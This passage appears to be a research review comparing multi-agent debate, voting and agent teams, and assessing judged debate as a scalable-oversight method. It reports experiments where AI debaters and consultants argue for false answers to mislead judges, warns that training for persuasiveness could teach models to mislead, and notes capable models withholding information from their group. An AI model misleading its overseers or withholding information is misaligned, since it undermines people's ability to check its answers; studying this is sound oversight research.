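Chen and colleagues blame debate's poor results on common formats' goals of winning or agreeing. In their ColMAD format, two debaters are instead told to supply missing evidence and accept each other's correct points before a judge decides. The judge is the same model as the first debater.

They tested it on error detection, in which the models decide whether an answer written by GPT-4 contains a mistake. The score, F2, combines the share of real errors found with the share of accusations that are correct, and gives more weight to finding errors. Average F2 scores over ten runs were:

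| Debaters, with the judge's model first | Better model alone | Told to win | Told to agree | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

ColMAD beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points, so the debate format matters. It beat consensus-seeking debate by 0.6 to 2.6 points. It scored below GPT-4o-mini alone when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and the weaker Mistral Small was the partner.

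F2 also rewards a method for reporting many errors. If 60% of the answers contained a mistake, a method that called every answer wrong would score 88. In a separate run, ColMAD and consensus-seeking debate differed by less than 0.3 points on F1, which weights precision and recall equally, for the two pairings of GPT-4o-mini and Llama.

Chen and colleagues support their account with a game-theoretic argument that competing debaters can settle into sending messages that give the judge no information about the truth. But their proof that ColMAD does at least as well compares the worst stable outcome of competitive debate with the best stable outcomes of the other two formats, so the ranking depends partly on which outcomes they chose to compare. They also acknowledge experiments in which competitive debate helped a judge.

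ColMAD compares better with repeated sampling than most debate methods do. At about 14,700 tokens per question, it beat votes over 14 samples from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. It also beat a vote that mixed samples from both, even when that vote used 28 calls. The results on mathematics were less clear. With two small models and 16 calls, ColMAD solved two more of the 30 AIME problems than a vote over the better model's samples, but scored 0.2 points lower on GSM8K.

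ColMAD's gains may not come from its collaborative goal. The method also checks quotations against the source text, asks debaters to look for flaws in their own claims, and skips the debate when the first answers agree. Competitive debate still scored lower when it skipped the same questions, so skipping does not explain ColMAD's lead over it. But the main experiments don't test models that revise their answers without messages from peers, or models that receive unrelated messages. A single model that checked its own quotations and looked again for flaws might therefore do as well.

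## Tasks with divided evidence or divisible work

On question sets such as GSM8K and MMLU, every agent receives the whole question. One agent can correct another's reasoning, but it has no evidence that the other lacks. Teams of people are also useful because their members know different things and can split up a job that is too large for one person. Ordinary question sets test neither advantage, so debate's poor results on them may not carry over to tasks where the evidence or the work is divided.

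### Why messages about a shared text add no information

Tran and Kiela give a mathematical reason to expect little from exchange when all the agents start from the same text. Let Y be the correct answer, C the text available to a single agent, and M the messages that several agents write on the basis of C. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much C reduces the uncertainty about Y. According to the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, processing a text cannot add information about the answer:

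I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C).

A similar argument applies to error rates. If a predictor that reads only the messages M is right 80% of the time, a predictor that has the original text C can generate the same messages, apply the same rule, and also be right 80% of the time. The best possible predictor with C is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible predictor with M.

Real models are far from the best possible predictor. A model's own chain of reasoning also comes from the question, so it adds no information in this sense, but it can raise accuracy considerably, as it did for GPT-4o-mini on MMLU. Debate, voting and longer reasoning all use compute to extract information a text already contains, and the theorem does not show which works best. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes the same point about debate and voting at equal tokens.

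The argument has two further limits. First, a debater usually reads the question as well as the messages, so it has as much information as a single agent. Second, Tran and Kiela accept that a model may use a long or noisy text poorly. The model then works from a degraded version of C, and the theorem does not guarantee that this version is more informative than messages written from the full text.

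Messages can add information when they draw on something outside the shared text, such as the result of running a program, a fact that only one model learned in training, or evidence that only one agent received.

### When agents have to exchange evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi illustrates divided evidence with three agents that each hold one random bit. The answer is the XOR of the three bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For the bits 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0.

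An agent that knows only its own bit is right half the time. Learning a second bit does not help, because the third still decides whether the count is odd or even. Only agents that pool all three bits can be right every time. Drawing more samples from agents with one bit each only produces more guesses. However, if those agents agreed in advance to vote for the opposite of their own bits, the majority would be right 75% of the time.

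When evidence is divided among agents, communication can help, but only if they mention what they know and use what the others tell them.

### Hidden-profile tasks

Hidden-profile tasks apply this idea to everyday decisions. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced them in 1985 to study how groups of people pool information. Everyone in the group knows some facts that favour a wrong option. Each member also has private facts, which favour the right option when combined with the other members' private facts, but nobody knows which facts the others lack. Groups tend to discuss the facts everyone knows and neglect the private ones.

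Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned this design into a benchmark of 65 tasks called HiddenBench. In one task, four agents choose between West City, which lies across a bridge, East Town, which lies beyond a tunnel, and North Hill. The shared facts describe supplies and shelter in the two towns and a mudslide on the trails to North Hill. The private facts are:

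- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the other two rule out the tunnel. That leaves the driveway to North Hill.

GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks. The researchers kept the 57 on which single GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own. They added five tasks from studies of people and three that they designed themselves. Accuracies in percent were:

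| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | One member with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1, three tasks | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7 | 67.1 | 98.1 |
| Average of 15 models, 65 tasks | 8 to 22, depending on the model | 30.1 | 80.7 |

Discussion helped most models, but even the best one scored 31 points lower after discussion than when it was given all the facts. A random guess in the example task would be right a third of the time. If the other tasks also have three options, the average group did no better than guessing even after discussion.

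To find out where discussion fails, the researchers made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. On 18 of the tasks, this raised accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could evidently use the facts once they saw them, so discussion had failed mainly because agents did not share what they knew.

The size of these gains is less certain because the starting scores are oddly low. On all 65 tasks, ordinary discussion scored about 34% with GPT-4.1 and 55% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers picked 15 of the 18 tasks at random, so chance in choosing tasks probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

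A less drastic rule also worked well. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarized the evidence and voted, scoring 80.0% with GPT-4.1 and 72.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same 18 tasks. Simply asking GPT-4.1 agents to share everything was less effective, reaching 46.7% on the three tasks in the table. Telling one of four agents to dissent raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

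More capable models do not necessarily share more information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models instructed to maximize their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it.

In HiddenBench, giving one agent all the facts is a practical alternative to discussion as well as an upper limit. Forcing agents to disclose their facts has much the same effect as putting every fact into one prompt, and the single prompt takes only one call. Discussion is worth testing where the facts can't be combined this way, for example because of privacy rules or because there is more text than one model can read.

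### A debate that beats the vote but not a guess

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test with Llama 3.1 8B and included a vote. Five agents choose among four candidates. All of them see four criteria that favour a decoy, and each also sees two of six further criteria that favour the right candidate. The experiment had 200 questions:

| Method | Accuracy, % | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5 | 777 |
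| Random guess | 25.0 | none |
| Debate with messages about other questions | 24.8 | 34,819 |
| Debate with real messages | 18.2 | 23,604 |
| Vote over five answers | 7.7 | 3,965 |
| Vote over thirty answers | 1.0 | 23,002 |

Debate beat the larger vote by 17.2 points (interval 12.0 to 22.8) at nearly the same number of tokens. This gap mainly reflects how badly the vote does here, so it is weaker evidence for debate than it would be in most equal-compute comparisons.

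In a separate analysis of the logs, 79% of the agents' first answers named the decoy. Adding more of these answers to the vote makes the decoy more likely to win, so accuracy fell as the vote grew. Anything that moves agents away from the decoy will therefore beat the vote, even if it gives them no information about the right candidate.

When an agent and its four peers had all named the decoy, the agent abandoned it 4.4% of the time after reading its peers' real messages and 63% of the time after reading irrelevant messages about other questions. If the agents that abandoned the decoy after reading irrelevant messages chose at random among the other three candidates, a third of them would be right, or about 21% of all agents in this situation. That is not far below the 24.8% that debate scored with irrelevant messages.

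The irrelevant messages were an imperfect control. Debates with them used 48% more tokens, and because the same four candidate names appear in every question, a message about another question could still recommend an available candidate. The 6.5-point gap between the two debates therefore does not prove that real messages did harm. But debate with real messages did not beat the irrelevant messages or a random guess, and it would have had to beat both to show that the agents had pooled their evidence.

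Incomplete disclosure explains part of the failure. All five agents mentioned both of their private criteria in only 6% of debates. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that this would happen in 0.9% of debates if the ten mentions were independent, which implies that agents mentioned at least 62% of their private criteria on average. Many debaters must therefore have read some of the missing evidence and still kept the decoy. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, used the evidence well once they had it.

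A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, did no better. In a smaller test with 50 questions, it answered all of them correctly when it had all the evidence and none when the evidence was divided. Private thinking made up 94% of the text it wrote.

### Teams that software designs

Some work is divisible even when one agent could see all the evidence. A research question may need several searches, and a different agent may do each one. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that design their own teams. These systems choose the agents' roles and the order of their work, either for each question or by searching over possible designs beforehand.

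The researchers compared these systems with a vote over five answers on four standard benchmarks. Two were GPQA Diamond and the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. In SWE-Bench Lite, a model repairs faults in real Python projects, and in BrowseComp-Plus it answers questions from a fixed collection of over 100,000 documents. They also built a finance task. With GPT-5, accuracies in percent and total costs were:

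| Task | Questions | Single pass | Vote over five | Best of the six systems | Cost of the vote | Cost of that system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 166 | 87.1 | 87.4 | 87.0 | $46 | $39 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics | 168 | 29.9 | 33.9 | 38.2 | $116 | $1,288 |
| SWE-Bench Lite | 168 | 43.9 | 57.1 | 56.0 | $286 | $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 268 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 81.6 | $67 | $126 |
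| Finance task | 588 | 48.5 | 57.0 | 63.0 | $478 | $910 |

The vote matched or beat the best system on three of the four standard benchmarks. On the mathematics questions, the best system, MAS-Zero, led by 4.3 points, or about seven questions, at eleven times the cost. Another system, MAS-Orchestra, achieved a similar lead there for less money, scoring 37.6% for $147. The costs include the search for a design. A user would pay for that search only once with a system that searches beforehand, but MAS-Zero searches again for each question.

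In practice, many of the systems amounted to voting. AFlow searches for a good workflow before the test, and half of its 14 final workflows ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. With GPT-5, DyLAN's agents agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases.

### The finance task and its missing control

Jwalapuram and colleagues designed the finance task to suit a team. Each problem contains a month of share prices and the transactions of two to six investors. The model must find the dates on which each investor could have reached a target profit, then name the investor with the earliest or latest such date. The calculations for each investor are independent, so agents can do them in parallel.

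The researchers also built a system by hand for this task:

1. One agent reads the problem and lists the investors, the profit target and the rule for choosing the winner.
2. A Python script starts a separate chain of work for each investor.
3. In each chain, one agent finds the relevant dates and prices, and another calculates the profit and the price the investor would need.
4. The script compares the results and names the winner.

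This system scored 96.5% with GPT-5 for $555, while the vote scored 57.0% for $478. With GPT-OSS-120B, it scored 36.1% against the vote's 26.1%, at about a third of the cost. With GPT-4o, it barely improved on the vote, scoring 22.6% against 22.1%, because the model still made mistakes in finding and calculating figures.

Neither chance nor a 16% difference in cost can explain the 39.5-point lead with GPT-5. But the lead does not show that several agents are better than one, because the hand-built system used a script to organize the work and make the final comparison, and the paper does not report that the vote had any code. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit also flags these tools as unmatched.

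The hand-built system also had a plan from people who knew how to solve the problems, while the voting method was given no plan. A fair control would give one GPT-5 agent the same plan and script and have it handle the investors one at a time. If that agent also scored about 96%, the plan and script would explain the gain, and the extra agents would mainly save time.

Separate agents may help by keeping irrelevant text out of each prompt, but the evidence for this is unclear. The paper estimates that the problems average about 4,300 tokens, which is short for GPT-5, yet it describes the text the system searches as more than 50,000 tokens long.

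Systems with the same tools can still differ in other ways. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that teams of small models can outperform much larger single models, even when the larger models have direct access to tools. That comparison changes both model size and system structure, so a single small agent with the same tools should be included as a baseline to separate the two effects.

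### Five structures with the same tools

In the preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks that require several steps of action. They gave every system the same tools and prompts. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

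The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without checking or voting. In the second kind, an orchestrator divides the task among workers and combines their findings. In the third, agents debate as peers, and the fourth combines an orchestrator with messages between workers. Average success rates in percent were as follows, with whole numbers where the preprint gives only a rounded change:

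| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Peer debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent, analysis of companies | 34.9 | 55 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8 | 21 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| WorkBench, office tasks | 62.9 | 56 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| PlanCraft, crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

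On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, the single agent scored 34.4% and the team with an orchestrator 27.8%.

Finance Agent and PlanCraft show how much the value of dividing work among agents depends on the task. In Finance Agent, a team can analyse a merger by having one agent read the news, another read the company's official filings and a third study the effect on operations. The single agent did these searches in sequence and searched less broadly. In PlanCraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three steps. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among different agents, although the first two jobs needed no separate agent.

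Every kind of team scored below the single agent on software repair, although the work might seem as divisible as financial research. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) likewise reports that two models working together on code do worse than one alone.

Kim and colleagues gave the single agent and the teams the same tools, but probably not the same compute. They say that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, yet they also report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. Their efficiency figures also suggest that compute was unequal. The single agent and the team with an orchestrator had almost the same overall success rate, 46.6% and 46.3%, but the team had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so it must have used about three times as many tokens.

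If so, the losses on PlanCraft are convincing, because the teams did worse with more compute. The gain on Finance Agent is harder to interpret. Independent agents, which never read one another's work, achieved 20 of the orchestrator's 28 points, so most of the gain could come from more searches and more text rather than from messages between workers. None of the five structures takes a majority vote over independent attempts. The single agent also averaged only 7 turns, compared with 28 for the team with an orchestrator, so a single agent that had to keep searching for 28 turns would be a better baseline.

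Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. Such a limit is plausible, because a better single agent leaves less room for improvement, but the evidence for 45% is weak. Peer debate gained 3.5 points on WorkBench, where the single agent scored 62.9%, while an orchestrator lost 6.6 points on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored 34.4%. The effect has a p-value of 0.4% in the statistical model, but this rises above 5% after either correcting for multiple tests or accounting for the fact that the results come from only six benchmarks.

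## Judged debates in which the judge cannot see the source text

In the standard test of judged debate, both debaters read a short story, and the judge must answer a question about it without reading it. The debaters therefore know more than the judge, just as future AI systems may know more than the people who supervise them.

The questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debate experiments mostly use its science-fiction stories, which are about 6,000 to 7,000 tokens long. Because the stories are fiction, judges can't rely on general knowledge. The researchers keep questions that readers answered correctly when they had unlimited time but most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds. Each question has four options, but the debates use only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

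### One trial, from question to verdict

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the procedure below. The example question and its arguments come from *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022).

1. The judge sees the question "What is the main concern of the alien ship?" and two answers. The ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed, either to its masters (the right answer) or to bounty hunters who are after them. Each debater gets one answer to defend.
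2. Both debaters write an opening argument of up to 150 words at the same time. A program compares their quotations with the story and marks each one as verified or unverified. Both sides can quote the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. One debater takes this literally, and the other argues that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.
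3. In two more rounds, the debaters read each other's earlier arguments and reply. The honest debater can now quote the ship's statement that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you", and can add that the story never mentions bounty hunters.
4. The judge reads the transcript, which has at most 900 words, and picks an answer. A human judge also states a confidence level. A model judges each transcript twice, with the order of the debaters swapped, because models tend to favour one position.

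The program can confirm that a sentence is in the story, but it can't confirm that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The judge has to infer that from the other debater's failure to quote a passage that mentions them.

### Reference points and persuasiveness

Three reference points help to interpret the judge's accuracy after a debate:

- **The judge alone** sees only the question and the two answers. A score well above 50% would suggest that the judge can guess the answers or, in the case of a model, saw the story in training.
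- **The judge with the full text** gives a rough upper limit.
- **Consultancy** has a lone consultant defend an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, while the judge asks questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced this baseline. A judge who always believes the consultant scores exactly 50%.

Researchers also test whether judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. This matters because a developer without an answer key could only reward debaters for winning. That training would help oversight if more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but it would teach models to mislead if they made judges less accurate.

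Khan and colleagues measure persuasiveness by how often the judge picks a debater's answer. Each pair of debaters argues every question twice, swapping sides, so that neither benefits from having the easier answer. The researchers then convert these win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

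A 100-point lead therefore corresponds to winning 64% of debates. The researchers use the answer key only after calculating the ratings. They have each model debate a copy of itself on new questions, score the judge's accuracy against the key, and compare that accuracy with the model's rating.

### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

The earliest of these experiments, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave 194 crowd workers acting as judges only 90 seconds with the story. They did better when they also saw quotations that writers had selected for each answer, but adding the writers' arguments did not help them further.

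The follow-up study by Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. When the judges had little incentive to abstain, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time after reading all the arguments. With only the text and the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The baseline was strong because it included quotations chosen by both sides.

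Later experiments hid the story completely. The judges' accuracies, in percent, were:

| Study | Debaters and consultants | Judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 54 | 76 |
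| *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | Llama 3 8B, trained | GPT-4-Turbo, trained | 68 | 77 |

**Human debaters.** Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's undergraduate debate team. The judge decided when to stop and lost a few points for each extra round. Debate's 10-point lead over consultancy comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The comparison was not fully controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy four months into the study and the group of debaters changed over time.

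Dishonest human consultants misled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence.

Consultancy looks worse by the probabilities judges stated than by its 74% accuracy. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 per extra round, so answering "50%" at the start and stopping would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most about 0.2 of the consultancy figure, so judges must often have been confident when they were wrong.

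Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 was the debater. GPT-4 argued poorly for false answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

**Model debaters.** To make their debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used another model call, without access to the story, to pick the most convincing one. Twenty-one human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, as they had been with human debaters. People without any help scored 60%, though on a different set of 24 questions. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

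The GPT-4-Turbo judge scored 48% alone and 92.5% with the full text. Debate closed about 62% of that gap, and consultancy closed 13%. Consultancy did badly partly because the judge was too easily persuaded. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

Khan and colleagues also rated 20 debaters, built from four models with different ways of selecting and revising arguments. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. However, the choice of model was the strongest predictor of a debater's rating, and a better model may also be better at finding evidence. The link between debaters' ratings and judges' accuracy was weaker when the model that selected the arguments differed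 from the judge.

The ratings also only roughly predicted human judges' accuracy. Judges were less accurate with debaters built on GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 than with those built on GPT-4-Turbo, but they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, whose ratings were 139 points apart.

Arnesen and colleagues tested whether the trend would hold when the debater was trained to win. They first trained Llama 3 8B on existing debate transcripts. In a second stage, which used no answer key, the model debated itself and wrote two versions of each speech. The researchers played out the debate from both versions and trained the model to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in the speaker's side.

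After the model was trained to debate, its win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points on 433 test questions. The trained debater's speeches contained nearly twice as many quoted words. Similar training made consultants more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

The paper reports a p-value below one in a million for the 4-point gain. With one debate per question, the value could not be that small, because McNemar's test would give about 15 in a million even if all 17 or so changed verdicts were improvements. The calculation probably counts several debates on each question, which does not remove the uncertainty from having only 433 questions.

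### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers gave the debaters other advantages over the judge. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, used 100 GSM8K problems and gave a calculator to some of the debaters but not to the judge. More persuasive debaters again led to better judgements. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) compared debate with consultancy on questions about images, and judges were again more accurate with debate.

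*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested model judges on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. A consultant arguing for the truth helped the judge more than a debate did, but one arguing for a falsehood sharply lowered accuracy. Debate was therefore safer for a judge that couldn't tell whether the consultant was arguing for the truth.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used no hidden text. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology before human judges with no expertise in them. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but did not improve after a consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Most of the weaker models that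 served as judges did not improve comparably after debate.

### Does the test measure more than the choice of quotations?

A judge who can't see the story lacks information, so almost any relevant passage will help. Debate could therefore succeed on QuALITY through two opposed debaters quoting useful passages, even if the judge can't follow or check their reasoning. That would be little evidence that debate helps a judge who sees a whole mathematical proof but can't find the mistake in it.

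Several results support this objection. Khan and colleagues' model judge became more accurate when they removed the debaters' arguments and left only the quotations, and less accurate when they removed the quotations instead. In a survey of 16 of their human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. The honest debater's poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of the mistaken verdicts in debates. In the early experiments by Parrish and colleagues, too, quotations helped and arguments did not.

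Hiding the source text limits a judge's information but not its reasoning skill, so these experiments can't show whether debate would compensate for a judge's weaker reasoning. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), which tested single judges without debates, illustrates the difference. A leading model without the source text was worse at finding errors than a mid-level model with it.

Defenders of the design give three main reasons for it:

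- **The judge has to use the debate.** A judge with the full text can ignore the debaters and answer the question directly.
- **Real overseers will lack information too.** Michael and colleagues argue that difficult scientific questions will draw on more material than a judge can read. Their human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.
- **Both sides have something to say.** On many other benchmarks, models conceded when they had to defend a false answer, which makes the judge's task too easy. A long story usually contains passages that appear to support either answer.

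Khan and colleagues also chose hidden text because other designs had failed. When the debaters and judge were copies of GPT-4 with the same information, debate beat the best single-model prompt on only one of ten benchmarks. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, either. These failures are good reasons to develop a debate method on QuALITY, but they also mean that the positive results come from a setting chosen partly because debate works there. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* likewise found that debate consistently beat direct answering only when the text was hidden.

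### Is consultancy too weak a baseline?

In consultancy, the adviser is told to defend a false answer half the time, which nobody who wanted advice would ask for. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that this makes consultancy too easy to beat, because it resembles a one-round debate with one side removed at random. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues similarly argue that debate's lead may show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

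Roger would let the consultant choose its answer and train it to be as convincing as possible. If the true answer is easier to defend, even a dishonest consultant would earn more reward by choosing it.

A researcher on the debate experiments replied to Roger that the even split keeps the comparison fair. If a consultant were right 90% of the time, a judge could score 90% by always agreeing, without supervising the model. With an even split, a judge who always agrees scores 50%, and can only do better by telling true arguments from false ones.

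The even split is also a worst case. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy to imitate training in which people reward answers they cannot check, so the model learns to sound right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. But ordinary users don't usually face a model that is wrong half the time.

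Roger accepted consultancy as a way to study how debate works, but not as the best alternative to debate. The remaining disagreement is about whether truth is easier to defend when the judge hears only one side. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, consultants were more convincing when they were right, which supports Roger. But this advantage shrank as the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, so it might not last with stronger models.

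Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compare the reward an agent would get for defending the truth with the reward for defending a falsehood, so they don't have to assume how often a consultant lies. If the judge gives a truthful agent's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying agent's answer 0.6, the difference in log scores is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. If the judge believes everyone, the difference is zero, however honest the agents are. On this measure, debate did best and consultancy did worse than the judge alone, though the test used only one judge model, GPT-4o-mini.

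A stronger baseline gives the judge arguments for both answers without letting the consultants read each other's. Arnesen and colleagues compared four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Judge accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68 |
| Two consultants judged separately, with the verdicts averaged | 72 |
| Two consultants judged side by side (double consultancy) | 75 |
| Debate | 77 |

Seven of the nine points by which debate beats a single consultant therefore come from the judge hearing and comparing both sides. The other two may not come from the debaters answering each other either, because the debaters and consultants had different training. Judges were as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side could answer the other, as after two-round debates. Khan and colleagues likewise found that extra rounds did not make model judges more accurate. *Collaborative Disagreement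 Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has since adopted double consultancy as a baseline, alongside the judge alone.

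## Judged debates in which the judge sees the whole problem

In a harder test of judged debate, the judge has the whole problem but lacks the skill to solve it. For example, the judge might be given a task description and a program that fails on one rare input. The judge already has all the information needed to find the fault, so a debate helps only if it makes the fault easier to see. The same judge answering alone is therefore a much stronger baseline than it is for questions about a story the judge hasn't read.

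### Mixed results in 2024

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* used 128 two-choice questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, a text was hidden from the judge, who saw everything in the other six. Five of those six contained only text, on general knowledge, common misconceptions, logic, science and grade-school mathematics, and the sixth had questions about images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was used for the debaters and consultants, and four models served as judges.

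Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. Compared with the judge answering alone, it did this on the five text-only sets with nothing hidden:

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 3.7%) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 10%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the debaters' own model | Lower |

The single gain is weak evidence, because a Bonferroni correction for four judges raises its p-value to about 15%. The researchers suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn much from the debates. They also suspect that developers train models to answer questions rather than to judge arguments.

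The study also tested Roger's open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses its own answer. The consultant chose correctly on 84% of questions in the five text-only sets. To see whether judges did more than agree with the consultant, the researchers separated the questions it got right from those it got wrong. Judges did well when the consultant was right and badly when it was wrong.

The researchers also separated right choices from wrong ones in open debate, where one debater defends its own choice and an opponent must attack it. Judges caught many more of the wrong choices than in open consultancy, but they also rejected more of the right ones. For the strongest judge, these effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy didn't show the improvement in catching wrong choices, which matters most for oversight.

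### A critic that may agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used open consultancy as their main baseline and let both debaters choose their positions:

1. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution.
2. Another copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution and states whether it agrees, with reasons.
3. Both write two rounds of speeches.
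4. A weaker model reads the problem and the whole exchange, then decides whether the solution is correct.

In open consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The researchers used 976 programming-contest problems from CodeContests+, where a program must pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model must work out a rule from example grids and produce a new grid exactly.

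Accuracy is a poor score for this task because it rewards a judge who always agrees. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) gives the example of a proposer whose solutions are right 60.8% of the time. A judge who accepted all of them would be 60.8% accurate and would never catch a mistake.

The researchers instead use macro-F1, which treats the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect" as equally important. Precision, P, is the share of one kind of verdict that is right. Recall, R, is the share of the solutions deserving that verdict that receive it. The F1 score for that verdict is

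F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. For the judge who always agrees, "correct" has a precision of 0.608 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.756. "Incorrect" gets zero because the judge never says it. Macro-F1 is therefore 0.378. Multiplied by 100, the scores for the five pairings of debater and judge were:

| Debaters and judge | Problems | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points (95% interval) |
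|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
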